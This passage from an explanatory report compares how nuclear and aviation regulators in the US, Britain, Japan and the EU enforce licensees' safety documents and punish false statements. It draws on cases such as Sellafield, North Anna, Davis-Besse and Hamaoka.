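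The policy's table of penalties uses a figure slightly below the legal maximum. Morgan Lewis' *Large Increase in NRC's Maximum Civil Monetary Penalty Amounts* (2022) explains that the NRC rounds the maximum down to a multiple of $10,000, which would now give $370,000. In 1996 the base penalties for Levels II and III were 80% and 50% of the maximum. The same percentages of $370,000 would be $296,000 and $185,000. The 1996 example would now come to $740,000 if the NRC found the violation and $370,000 if the licensee did. These sums show how the scale has moved, but the NRC would calculate a real penalty under the 2026 policy.

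The NRC took 71 "escalated" (more serious) enforcement actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). These totals include actions against individuals and organisations without a licence, so they do not show how often reactors depart from their FSARs. They do suggest that the NRC was still pursuing serious violations despite the upheaval in its rules.

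### Britain's enforcement model

ONR has no set scale of fines like the NRC's, and only a court can fine a licensee. ONR's own measures range from advice to legally binding orders. Inspectors use ONR's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* to help choose among them, but the final decision is a matter of their judgement.

An inspector who sees a risk of serious injury deals with that first, if necessary by ordering the work to stop. Otherwise, the inspector begins with the gap between what the licensee is doing and what it should be doing. The size of the gap depends on how bad the consequences were or could have been, and on whether the controls against them are acceptable, weakened or absent. When the potential consequences are serious, the risk is "substantial" if the controls are weakened and "extreme" if there are no adequate controls.

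The inspector then asks how clearly the law told the licensee what to do. A "defined" standard prescribes what the licensee must do and leaves no alternative. An "established" standard sets a clear goal but lets the licensee choose how to reach it. An "interpretive" standard comes from accepted practice that may not be published. The two answers together give a baseline:

| Risk | Defined standard | Established standard | Interpretive standard |
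|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Notice or direction; consider prosecution | Notice or direction; consider prosecution | Notice or direction |
| Substantial | Notice or direction | Enforcement letter | Enforcement letter |
| Moderate | Enforcement letter | Advice | Advice |
| Nominal | Advice | No action | No action |

Suppose again that a safety case depends on monthly tests of the emergency feed pumps, but the crew tests them quarterly. Losing the pumps could have serious consequences, and the missed tests weaken a control without removing it, so the risk is substantial. The response then depends on the standard. The duty to have adequate arrangements is a goal, so under that duty an inspector would probably send a letter. But if the plant maintenance schedule sets a monthly interval and the licence requires the licensee to follow that schedule, the inspector could argue that the standard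 is defined and serve a notice.

In an enforcement letter, ONR identifies the legal duty, explains the problem and states when it expects the licensee to comply. Ignoring the letter is not itself an offence, but it makes stronger action likely. ONR normally prosecutes a licensee that disobeys an improvement notice. The licensee has 21 days to appeal against the notice to an employment tribunal, and the notice is suspended until the tribunal decides the appeal or the licensee withdraws the appeal.

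The inspector next considers the licensee's record, including earlier warnings, similar incidents and any attempt to save money by ignoring the law. These factors can only make the response tougher. Wider considerations, such as the public interest or the effect on safety elsewhere, can make it tougher or more lenient. An ONR manager may also approve a response below the baseline but must justify it in writing. ONR's *Enforcement* (2024), an earlier version of the model, said one reason could be that the licensee had already fixed the problem. The current version gives different examples, so licensees may now get less explicit credit for prompt repairs in Britain than in the United States.

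ONR uses a separate scale for failures in paperwork that does not directly control a risk. The 2024 guide gave failing to submit a safety case as an example of complete non-compliance, and submitting an inadequate one as a lesser failure. The baseline enforcement response to complete non-compliance with an established standard was then a letter, but ONR has since raised it to a notice or direction.

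Even when the score is high, ONR can prosecute in England and Wales only if it has enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction and concludes that a prosecution is in the public interest. In Scotland, the public prosecutor decides whether to prosecute. The 2024 guide lists cases in which ONR would normally prosecute, including persistent and significant poor compliance, reckless disregard of requirements and wilfully false information about a significant risk.

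### Sellafield's security plan

Sellafield, in north-west England, stores the world's largest stockpile of plutonium. Sellafield Ltd, the state-owned company that runs the site, must have an ONR-approved security plan, and the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 require it to follow that plan. Security plans are separate from safety cases, but the legal duty to follow them is structured much like the offshore duty to conform. The 2024 guide classed an approved security plan as a defined standard, the category that draws the strongest response.

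The company pleaded guilty in June 2024 to three offences, which ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* (2024) sets out. Each was a failure to comply with the approved plan:

- By March 2023, it had not adequately protected sensitive nuclear information on its computer network.
- By March 2021, it had not arranged annual checks of its operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, by an authorised tester.
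- By March 2022, it had not arranged the same annual checks of its ordinary information technology.

The prosecution was the first under the 2003 regulations. At a hearing in August 2024, ONR's barrister said that the breaches were not merely "technical" and that ONR had raised problems for years, according to a Financial Times report republished as IENE's *UK Nuclear Waste Site Failed to Heed Warnings Over Cyber Risks* (2024). In late 2022, tests requested by ONR found weaknesses that could have let hackers into the network. In April 2022, a subcontractor had emailed himself 4,000 documents, 13 of them officially sensitive, without setting off an alert. The company replied that most were the man's personal files and that it had lost no sensitive information. Its barrister told the court that there had been no successful attack and that an intruder could not have caused a catastrophe.

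ONR agreed there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. But one of its inspectors had noted in 2023 that a successful ransomware attack could disrupt work to reduce the site's hazards, and that restoring normal computer operations might take up to 18 months. Sellafield's staff had also recognised that a phishing email or a malicious insider could compromise important systems.

The absence of an attack matters less to ONR than it might to a court. Under ONR's current model, inspectors assessing security must assume that an attack is certain, so a plant gets no credit for not having been attacked. A sentencing court considers how blameworthy the offender was and the harm it caused or might foreseeably have caused, as the Court of Appeal explained in *R v Sellafield Limited* (2014), an earlier case against the same company.

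In October 2024 the Chief Magistrate, Paul Goldspring, fined Sellafield Ltd £332,500 for cybersecurity failings and ordered it to pay £53,253.20 in costs. He placed its culpability at the high end of medium. Martin reports in *Sellafield, UK's largest nuclear site, fined £330,000 for cybersecurity failings* that Goldspring called the failings serious but noted that there was no evidence of resulting harm, and that he attributed the failings to the industry's difficulty in recruiting qualified staff. The rules allowed an unlimited fine, and ONR had not asked for a particular amount. The year before, a court had fined the company £400,000 for a single health and safety breach.

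The company is state-owned, so the fine came largely out of public money, and the conviction may have put more pressure on its managers than the fine did. ONR said that the site had made progress over the previous year under new leadership and with more resources. The case also shows that a site can depart from its approved plans for a long time, even in a heavily supervised industry. ONR's security inspectors check only a sample of what those plans promise, and between checks they depend on what the company tells them. Sellafield had assured ONR, according to Martin, that it was carrying out the annual checks, but none of the three charges was about that assurance.

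## When is an inaccurate statement to a nuclear regulator an offence in itself?

In American nuclear regulation, an untrue assurance like Sellafield's can be a violation in itself, even if everyone at the company believed it. The violation is civil and becomes a crime only if somebody lied on purpose. British law punishes a false statement if the person who made it was at least reckless. Japan is considering whether to make false statements in reactor applications a crime.

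### The geological fault at North Anna

Section 186 of the US Atomic Energy Act allows the NRC to revoke a licence for "any material false statement in the application", and the Act also allows fines. The leading case on material false statements concerns the Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO), which applied to build four reactors at North Anna in Virginia. Between 1968 and 1973, VEPCO gave regulators false information, including about a geological fault at the site.

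A licensing board within the NRC found 12 false statements and fined VEPCO $60,000. This was the most severe penalty the board had imposed in its 13-year history, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975). After appeals inside the agency, the Commission, the appointees who head the NRC, found seven material false statements in 1976 and set the penalty at $32,500. VEPCO and a local environmental group both challenged that decision in court.

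All sides agreed that VEPCO believed its statements when it made them. The company argued that the Commission had misread section 186, but in *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), the Fourth Circuit upheld the Commission on every point, including its ruling that a company can be liable for a false statement without knowing that it is false.

The Commission had also ruled that silence can be a false statement if it concerns an issue of major importance to a licensing decision. VEPCO had twice failed to present evidence of suspected faulting at hearings on its construction permits, and had not passed on reports by its geology consultant.

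The Commission treated information as material if a reasonable member of its staff should consider it in doing the job, even if it would not change the outcome. In a separate case, the agency had already decided that the North Anna site was stable and that VEPCO could safely build there despite the fault. The statements about the fault were still material, because the staff needed the facts to reach that conclusion.

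The Commission cleared VEPCO on two charges concerning a consultant's opinion. The Fourth Circuit accepted this because the consultant sincerely held the opinion and had based it on investigations that were neither inadequate nor negligent. It added that nothing in the record suggested the Commission would excuse an insincere opinion, or a false statement disguised as opinion. Safety documents contain many expert judgements of this kind. On this reasoning, an engineer who honestly and carefully concludes that a weld will last 40 years has not made a false statement if the weld fails after 30.

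VEPCO's honesty did affect the penalty. The environmental group called the $32,500 penalty too low, but the court found it reasonable because the company had not intended to deceive. A 1977 Justice Department memorandum had recommended against prosecuting VEPCO.

### Why the NRC wrote a new rule

After North Anna, the NRC used the label "material false statement" for innocent mistakes as well as lies. Most people understood it as an accusation of lying, and the Commission worried that companies and their staff would withhold information for fear of the label. A few commenters on the proposed change wanted to keep the label, arguing that its stigma encouraged companies to report promptly and fully.

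The Commission agreed with the critics of the old policy and voted for a new rule. Chilk (1987), in *Staff Requirements*, recorded the vote and circulated the Commission's reasons. These included the stigma and the limited scope of section 186, which, read literally, covers only statements in licence applications and in answers that the NRC has demanded. The Commission also based the new rule on its wider powers, so that the rule would cover every communication.

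Under the first duty in the NRC's *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), the information that a licensee or applicant gives the NRC, and the records that the NRC requires it to keep, must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The duty does not mention knowledge or intention. The Commission regarded it as the North Anna standard under a less insulting name, and kept the old label, "material false statement", for egregious cases.

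The clerk in the earlier pump example, who recorded twelve tests by mistake, committed no offence in Britain. An American licensee would breach 50.9 if the same mistake appeared in a record the NRC requires, because the number of tests could influence an inspector.

### What a licensee must volunteer

Under the second duty in 50.9, a licensee must tell the NRC within two working days of identifying information with a significant implication for public health and safety or for national security. The duty does not apply where a more specific rule already requires a report.

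A licensee breaks this second duty only if it fails to report information it has itself identified as significant. The North Anna decision had called for "full disclosure of material data", which left companies to guess what the NRC would consider material. The Commission thought it fairer to judge licensees by what they had recognised as significant.

This gives companies a reason not to evaluate worrying findings, since a finding they never evaluate may never be identified as significant. The NRC answered that its staff could look for objective signs that a company had recognised a finding's significance. If an engineer writes a memo calling a crack a serious danger and managers meet to discuss it, the company would find it hard to argue later that nobody had recognised the danger. If the engineer just files a photograph of the crack and no one looks at it again, the second duty probably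 does not apply. The company could still break the first duty if it later sends the NRC an inspection report that leaves the crack out.

### When a licensee corrects itself

If accuracy is compulsory, correcting a report looks like admitting that the original was a violation. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American advocacy group, raised this with the NRC in *Compliance with Federal Regulation 10 CFR 50.9, Completeness and Accuracy of Information* (2010). That year, the operator of the FitzPatrick plant had corrected its reports on radioactive releases for 2004 to 2008, and the operator of Oyster Creek had revised its report for 2009. The NRC cited neither operator, but it identified an apparent violation at the Robinson plant over a report about an emergency diesel generator problem. Lochbaum asked what criteria explained the difference.

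Under the policy that the Commission adopted with the rule in 1987, NRC staff were to consider how easy the error was to detect, how quickly the licensee corrected it, who found it, and whether the NRC had relied on it in the meantime. The NRC would generally take no action if the licensee promptly found and corrected the error before the agency relied on the information or raised a question about it.

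That does not obviously cover FitzPatrick, which corrected some figures more than five years after the period they described. Materiality may be a better explanation. UCS reasoned that a report accurate in all material respects would not need correcting, but companies also correct errors too small to influence anyone. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the NRC has excused a violation or decided there was none.

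### From honest error to crime

The consequences become heavier as the speaker's state of mind becomes worse, and they begin to reach individuals as well as the company.

| State of mind | The company | The individual |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Violates 50.9 if the error is material | Usually faces no NRC sanction |
| Careless disregard for the truth | Commits a more serious violation of 50.9 | Usually faces no NRC sanction, unless licensed as a reactor operator |
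| Knowledge that the information is wrong | Commits the most serious kind of violation, and possibly a crime | May face a ban from nuclear work under 10 CFR 50.5, and prosecution |

The importance of the information can also raise the severity of a violation. Under the 1987 policy, an inaccuracy was a Level II violation, the second most serious, if a supervisor or other responsible official showed careless disregard for the truth. It was also Level II if accurate information would probably have led the NRC to take a different regulatory position, so an honest error could rank as high as a careless one. It was Level III if accurate information would probably have prompted an extra inspection or a formal request for information.

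The NRC was more lenient about oral statements, because people speak without time to check their facts. It would not normally act on an honest mistake in an unsworn oral statement unless the mistake involved significant information provided by a responsible official. A company could lose that protection if it received a transcript containing the error and did not correct it in good time.

For many years the NRC mainly sanctioned companies. An employee dismissed for falsifying records could find work at another plant without the new employer knowing, and the NRC gave this as one reason for sanctioning individuals directly. In 1991 it adopted the Deliberate Misconduct Rule (10 CFR 50.5 for reactors). According to the NRC (1996), the rule covers people with or without a licence who deliberately cause a violation, or who deliberately give materially incomplete or inaccurate information to the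 NRC, a licensee or a contractor. The NRC can take action against reactor operators, who hold personal licences, without proving deliberate misconduct.

The criminal provision is 18 U.S.C. 1001, a general federal law that prohibits knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to the federal government, or concealing a material fact from it by a trick or scheme. The maximum prison term is normally five years. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, regardless of any civil action the NRC takes.

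### Davis-Besse

In 2001 engineers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in some of the metal tubes, called nozzles, through which control rods enter the top of a reactor. That August the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors about their past inspections. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to check their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which ran the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown the following spring.

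To get the delay, the company made its past inspections sound more thorough than they were. Its letters and presentations led the NRC to believe that staff had seen most of the reactor's lid during earlier shutdowns and that boric acid deposits from the cooling water had hidden only limited areas. The deposits had actually covered much of the lid, and workers had left some in place when the reactor restarted in 2000.

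The NRC let Davis-Besse run until mid-February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid. Only a stainless steel lining, less than a centimetre thick, still held back the high-pressure water. The plant stayed shut for two years.

In 2005 the NRC proposed a civil penalty of $5.45 million, its largest ever, most of it for running the reactor with the leak. In January 2006 the company admitted that its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC. It agreed to pay $28 million as part of a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors drop a charge if the company meets set terms.

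Prosecutors also charged two former employees and a contractor under 18 U.S.C. 1001. Juries acquitted the contractor but convicted David Geisen, an engineering manager, and Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer, on some counts. Both men received probation and fines of a few thousand dollars, and Geisen also spent four months confined to his home.

The NRC had separately banned Geisen from nuclear work for five years under 50.5. In 2009, after he had served more than three years of the ban, an NRC licensing board overturned it, finding that NRC staff had not proved he knew the statements were false. The Commission upheld that ruling in 2010, the same year an appeal court upheld his conviction. A criminal conviction is supposed to be harder to obtain than a civil sanction, but the jury could have convicted him for deliberate ignorance, meaning that he had avoided learning the truth, while 50.5 required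 actual knowledge.

The NRC (2014) proposed extending the rule to cover deliberate ignorance, citing court decisions that treat people who blind themselves to the facts as if they knew them. The rule still appears not to cover it. In February 2026, the NRC version of the rule for spent fuel storage still referred to information that the person "knows to be incomplete or inaccurate".

### The British offence

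Section 33 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires at least recklessness, which is a higher level of fault than 50.9 requires. VEPCO's honest belief would have been a defence in Britain, unless the company had been reckless in forming it. But section 33 covers some reckless statements that 18 U.S.C. 1001 may not cover.

An honest mistake that makes the safety case inadequate still puts a British licensee in breach of condition 23 of its licence. ONR can then require a better case without investigating what anyone knew. The need to prove a state of mind may also help explain why prosecutors prefer to charge departures from stated practice. To prosecute Sellafield for its assurances, they would probably have had to show what the people giving those assurances knew, whereas they could prove the missed checks from the records.

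### The earthquake data for Hamaoka

Chubu Electric's only nuclear plant, Hamaoka, is on Japan's Pacific coast, in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The company shut it down at the government's request in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster. To restart two of the reactors, Chubu had to convince the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) that they met new safety standards. To do so, it had to estimate the strongest shaking the site might experience.

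Chubu told the NRA that it had generated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and chosen the one closest to the average. A committee of outside lawyers found that staff had instead picked the wave they wanted first, then chosen 19 others that made it look average (Xinhua, *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator*, 2026).

Suppose a fair set of waves would average 1,000 units of shaking, but the company wants one that averages 800. It can run the calculation repeatedly and keep only results that average about 800. Every wave in the final set comes from a real calculation, so a reviewer who checks each one may find nothing wrong, even though the company's explanation of how it selected them is false.

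The committee found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. It traced the falsification back to 2012 or earlier, and said staff had felt pressured by senior management over delays to the restart. Senior managers dismissed concerns that whistleblowers raised in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

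The regulator did not detect the deception during its review. In September 2023 it accepted Chubu's maximum of 1,200 gal (about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity) as reasonable, according to Xinhua's *日本监管部门将滨冈核电站数据造假定为最严重级别* (2026). It learned of the problem from an outside tip in February 2025, and Chubu disclosed it publicly in January 2026.

The NRA then halted its review, decided to inspect the company's headquarters and ordered Chubu to report on what had happened. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric to Face On-Site Probe over N-Plant Data Fraud* (2026) reports that the company could be punished for refusing that order or answering it falsely. But Japan's reactor law had no equivalent penalty for false statements in the original application. Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Criminal Penalties for N-Plant Data Fraud* (2026) reports that in May the NRA decided to consider an amendment that would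 make such statements a crime, and that it hopes the government will submit a bill in 2027.

The consequences for Chubu have been severe even without that offence. In September it said that it would withdraw its applications and that its president and chairman would resign. On 9 December 2026 the NRA provisionally rated the misconduct at the most serious of its four levels. According to Jiji Press' *Hamaoka N-Plant Safety Screenings Could Face Lengthy Delay* (2026), the NRA had made a similar assessment of failures in antiterrorism measures at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. It barred that plant's operator from running it from April 2021 until December 2023.

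All five NRA commissioners also backed a proposal to refuse to review Hamaoka even if Chubu applies again. Officials proposed a further investigation of 1,000 to 2,000 hours, which the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, expects to take years, according to Jiji Press' *(Update) Hamaoka N-Plant Safety Screenings Could Face Lengthy Delay* (2026). The NRA was due to make final decisions on both proposals by the end of December.

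## What must aviation safety documents state, and what follows when practice differs?

Aviation safety arguments are spread across several organisations' documents, rather than collected in one document like a nuclear safety case. The manufacturer argues that its design is safe, the airline shows that it can maintain and fly the aircraft properly, and the air traffic service makes a separate argument about its equipment, procedures and controllers. Each organisation needs its own approval. Most of the reasoning in these documents is not legally binding, but regulators turn some of the conclusions into legal requirements, such as an interval between inspections or a limit on where a drone may fly.

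### Aircraft design

To sell a new airliner in the United States, a manufacturer needs a type certificate, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval of the design. Under *Compliance with applicable requirements*, section 21.20 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the applicant must show the FAA that it has met every applicable requirement, explain how it has shown this, and provide a statement certifying that it has complied. The U.S. Code also requires the applicant to certify that its design data demonstrate compliance and that, wherever the design does not meet a standard, other factors make it equally safe.

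Even if an aircraft meets every specific standard, section 21.21 requires the FAA to find that no feature makes it unsafe for its category. ARSA (2024), a trade association for repair stations, reprints the section in its training material.

The statement of compliance is short, and the evidence for it is in other documents. For equipment such as hydraulics, electrical power and flight controls, the main document is the system safety assessment, which must meet the standard in 14 CFR 25.1309. Engineers list the ways each function could fail, judge how severe each failure would be, and show that the more severe failures are less likely.

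| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or a little more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 (no calculation needed) |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly some injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
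| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

These probabilities come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance. The regulation describes them in words. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the working life of all aircraft of that type. It must also never result from a single failure, however unlikely that failure is.

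The figure of one in a billion comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours, and that faults in the design of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They concluded that such faults should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up every possible fault to check this was impractical, so they assumed for convenience that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, which is one in a billion flight hours. The FAA describes the resulting figures as guidelines, not as targets for the accident rate.

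The FAA will not accept a calculated probability below one in a billion as proof that a failure is extremely improbable if experience shows that the failure does happen. The applicant should identify and justify its assumptions, and build in extra margin if it cannot verify a critical assumption.

The FAA treats human error differently because it does not think anyone can usefully quantify it. The applicant must verify, with pilots and if necessary in a simulator, that the crew would recognise a warning and have time to act on it. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of pilot response times. In *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (Federal Register, 2024), the FAA then proposed that makers of large aircraft disclose safety-critical information during and after certification.

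### A hidden failure, worked through

Suppose a duct carries hot air past the wiring for an aircraft's flight controls. A valve shuts off the air if the duct bursts, but if the valve has already jammed open, the heat destroys the wiring and the crew lose control. The equipment is hypothetical, but the failure rates come from an example in the FAA's guidance.

The duct bursts once in 10 million flight hours. The valve jams four times in a million hours, and nobody notices because it is normally open. If mechanics test it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has jammed by the next test is about 4 in 1,000. Multiplying this by the chance of a burst gives 4 in 10 billion per flight hour, which is within the target.

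Since September 2024, however, this design has not been good enough. The FAA explained in its *System Safety Assessments* (2024) that the earlier rules had let it certify aircraft in which a hidden failure could combine with another failure to cause a catastrophe. If two failures together would be catastrophic, and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must now also show that:

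- it would be impractical to add further protection, such as a sensor that detects a jammed valve;
- once the hidden failure has happened, the chance of the catastrophe is no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour; and
- the chance that the hidden failure is present is no more than 1 in 1,000.

The duct is reliable enough to pass the second test, but the valve fails the third by a factor of four. If a sensor is impractical, the manufacturer can solve the problem by having mechanics test the valve every 250 hours.

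That test becomes a "certification maintenance requirement", and the manufacturer must list it among the airworthiness limitations in the aircraft's maintenance instructions. Before the 2024 revision, manufacturers set such inspections by industry practice, but no regulation required them to. Under 14 CFR 91.403, no airline or other operator may fly an aircraft without following the inspection intervals in its airworthiness limitations. The calculation behind the interval remains background, much like the "bases" of a reactor's technical specifications.

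An airline that tests the valve only every 750 hours breaks the limit, even though this raises the combined risk to just 3 in 10 billion, well below one in a billion. The FAA accepts that failure rates are uncertain enough to justify small adjustments and exceptional short extensions, but these must be controlled, so they don't cover an airline that simply lets the test slip.

### Air traffic services

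Regulation (EU) 2017/373 comes closer to requiring a nuclear-style safety case. When an air traffic service provider changes its "functional system", meaning its equipment, procedures and staff, it must assess the safety of the change. It must also show, through "a complete, documented and valid argument", that its safety criteria are valid and that the changed system will meet them and continue to meet them.

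The criteria must be specific enough to check. Normally, they must support a prediction that the system will be at least as safe after the change as before. The service must argue that later improvements will make up for any temporary fall in safety, and must justify a permanent one by pointing to other benefits.

For example, suppose a control centre wants to replace the software that shows controllers where aircraft are. The safety criterion might be that controllers lose this display no more often than they do now. The hazards would include a frozen screen and a label attached to the wrong aircraft, and a separate backup display might reduce the risk from both. The assessment must cover how the software interacts with everything around it, the move from the old system to the new one, and planned operation with part of the system not working.

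The service must also state what it will monitor afterwards to show that it still meets the criteria. For example, if it promised no more than one frozen screen a month, an inspector could check its logs between major reviews to see whether it had kept to that limit.

Regulators examine only some arguments. The service notifies them of a planned change, and they must review the change if the argument is likely to be complex or unfamiliar and the possible consequences are severe enough. The service may not put a change under review into operation until the regulator has approved the argument. It may make other changes on its own assurance.

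### Drones in Britain

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) lets people fly small drones in low-risk ways without individual approval. Riskier flights, such as inspecting a power line when the pilot cannot see the drone, need an operational authorisation. For years the CAA asked applicants for an operating safety case. Since April 2025, most have instead used a standard method, the UK Specific Operations Risk Assessment.

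The applicant first describes the flight and scores the risk of the drone hitting people on the ground and the risk of it hitting another aircraft. The ground score depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people live below. The applicant can lower it with precautions, such as flying when few people are outdoors or fitting a parachute. The two scores together determine which of six levels the operation falls into. At higher levels, the applicant needs stronger evidence about its equipment, training and procedures.

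If the CAA is satisfied, it grants an authorisation with conditions, which may cover the type of drone, the area, the height and the precautions that reduced the score. The operator must keep to these conditions, so any of those precautions they include become binding. A company that won approval by promising a parachute cannot remove it to save weight, even for a flight over an empty field.

### Conforming to the design and being safe to fly

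A type certificate covers a design, but each aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate. Under American law, the aircraft must conform to its approved design and be in a condition for safe operation. Both requirements continue to apply after delivery, because 14 CFR 91.7 forbids anyone to operate an aircraft that is not airworthy.

An aircraft built exactly to its approved design can still be unsafe, for example if a tyre has worn through. Another aircraft may have flown safely for years with an unapproved bracket, which may even be stronger than the original, and still fail to conform to its design. The FAA does not have to prove that the bracket is dangerous. The system safety assessment, strength calculations and test flights all concerned the approved design, so they are evidence for this aircraft only if it matches that design. The NRC used similar reasoning when it penalised reactor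 operators for harmless changes that nobody had evaluated.

Manufacturers must state that their products conform. For instance, *Statement of conformity*, section 21.53 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an applicant to submit such a statement for each aircraft or part it presents to the FAA for tests.

The FAA (2019) proposed a penalty of more than $3.9 million against Boeing over slat tracks, which guide movable panels on the front of the wing. It alleged that Boeing had fitted about 133 aircraft with tracks weakened by a plating process, and had then presented the aircraft as ready for airworthiness certification. The alleged violation was presenting aircraft with nonconforming parts, so it did not depend on a track breaking.

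The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals against some FAA sanctions, has held that not every scratch, dent or missing screw means that an aircraft no longer conforms. Conformity depends on how the defect affects the aircraft's design, construction or performance. A repair that the FAA has approved also becomes part of what the aircraft should conform to. An airline that finds an unapproved bracket can therefore remove it or seek approval for it, much as a reactor operator can restore the reactor or justify the change.

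### Correcting mistakes without a penalty

The FAA's response to a deviation depends mainly on why it happened. Since 2015 the agency has preferred to correct honest mistakes without a sanction. Its current policy, *Federal Aviation Administration Compliance Program* (2022), applies to airlines, manufacturers, pilots and mechanics. If a deviation comes from a flawed procedure, a simple mistake, a lack of understanding or diminished skills, FAA staff look for the root cause and agree on a remedy. They must document the remedy and verify that it works.

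These "compliance actions" range from a correction on the spot to remedial training, according to Aviation Week's *Point Of Law*, a column by the aviation lawyer Kent Jackson. If an airline missed the 250-hour valve test because someone typed 520 into its planning software, the FAA might have the airline test the valve at once, correct the entry and check every other interval that the same person entered. It might not add a fine, since that would not make the valve any safer.

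The FAA considers legal enforcement appropriate when:

- somebody acted intentionally or recklessly;
- the deviation created an unacceptable risk, whatever the motive;
- the company or person refuses or fails to put the problem right; or
- the law requires enforcement.

Repeated deviations may also lead to enforcement. If a certificate holder no longer seems competent or qualified, the FAA may order retraining or take legal action.

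The programme is only policy, so the FAA can change it without the full rulemaking process. After a near-collision in Chicago in February 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy suggested that pilots who disobey air traffic controllers should lose their licences. Jackson worried that this could mean a return to heavy-handed enforcement. In January 2026, according to an FAA notice in the Federal Register, the agency removed its staff's discretion in some drone cases by making legal enforcement mandatory when an operator endangers the public, breaks airspace restrictions or uses the drone in another crime.

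**Voluntary disclosure.** A company can also report its own violation, and under FAA guidance it normally avoids a civil penalty if it meets five conditions. It must tell the FAA promptly, before the agency learns of the violation in some other way. The violation must be inadvertent and must not cast doubt on whether the company is qualified to hold its certificate. The company must stop the violation at once and have, or be developing, a comprehensive fix that satisfies the FAA. Manufacturers can use this route as well as airlines, and the FAA's *Compliance and Enforcement Actions (CEA)* (2023) sets out how the staff who oversee manufacturers should process disclosures.

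These terms resemble the leniency the NRC offered reactor operators who searched for old gaps between stated and actual practice. Government auditors have criticised how the FAA has run its programme.

Under an Aviation Safety Action Program, pilots, mechanics and other airline employees can report their own mistakes to a committee that includes the airline and the FAA, usually without facing legal enforcement. The scheme excludes reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or intentional falsification. The FAA therefore treats lying differently from making a mistake, and an employee cannot avoid enforcement for a deliberately false signature by reporting it.

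### False records and unreported failures

For designs and manufacturing, 14 CFR 21.2 has long prohibited any "fraudulent, intentionally false, or misleading statement" in an application for approval or in a record kept, made or used to show compliance. The FAA can refuse, suspend or revoke a certificate for a violation. *14 CFR Part 3*, which applies more generally, now also has a subpart on falsification, alteration and omission, so a company needs to check both.

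In American aviation cases, a statement is intentionally false if it misstates a material fact and the person who made it knew it was untrue. Fraud also requires that the person intended to deceive and that someone acted on the statement. The word "misleading" is harder to interpret. In section 21.2, "intentionally" appears before "false" but not before "misleading", so the FAA could argue that a careless half-truth violates the rule. A company would reply that a rule with "falsification" in its title should not apply to honest people.

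A mechanic who signs for a valve test without doing it has made an intentionally false record, which is covered by a separate rule for maintenance records, 14 CFR 43.12. An engineer who enters the wrong failure rate by mistake has not made an intentionally false statement, though the design may fail 14 CFR 25.1309 once someone corrects the figure. The American nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.9, is stricter about such mistakes.

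14 CFR 21.3 also requires the holder of a type certificate to report any failure, malfunction or defect in its product that it determines has caused one of a list of serious events. The list includes fires caused by equipment failure, engine failures, and flight control faults that interfere with normal control of the aircraft. The company must also report a defect that has left its quality system and that it determines could cause such an event. The report is normally due within 24 hours of that determination. The company need not report a failure if it determines that improper maintenance or use was the cause.

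The phrase "it determines" leaves the same gap as the nuclear duty to report significant information. If a manufacturer never analyses an airline's reports of jammed valves, it may argue that the 24-hour reporting period never began. But it cannot ignore such reports indefinitely, because 14 CFR 21.137 requires its quality system to include a process for receiving and investigating feedback on failures in service.

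### Findings in the European Union

European aviation regulators sort violations into two levels. The wording varies slightly between sectors, and the rules for airlines are typical.

A Level 1 finding is a significant non-compliance that lowers safety or seriously endangers flight. The regulator must immediately prohibit or limit the activity, and can suspend or revoke the certificate until the company has fixed the problem. A Level 2 finding is a less serious non-compliance. The company initially gets up to three months to correct it, and the regulator can extend this if the company has a satisfactory plan. If the company does not produce an acceptable plan or misses the deadline, the regulator raises the finding to Level 1.

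A company can receive either kind of finding for breaking the regulations or for failing to follow its own procedures and manuals. European aviation law, like Britain's offshore rules, therefore makes departing from those documents a violation in itself.

If a company obtained its certificate, or kept it valid, by falsifying the evidence it submitted, the finding is automatically Level 1. The regulator does not have to show that the falsification made any flight less safe. Fraudulent use of the certificate and refusing the regulator access to the company's premises are also Level 1 findings. All three make it hard for a regulator to trust anything else the company tells it.

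If the European Union Aviation Safety Agency itself issued a certificate, the European Commission can also fine the holder for an intentional or negligent breach. The maximum fine is 4% of annual income or turnover, which could be billions of euros for a large manufacturer.

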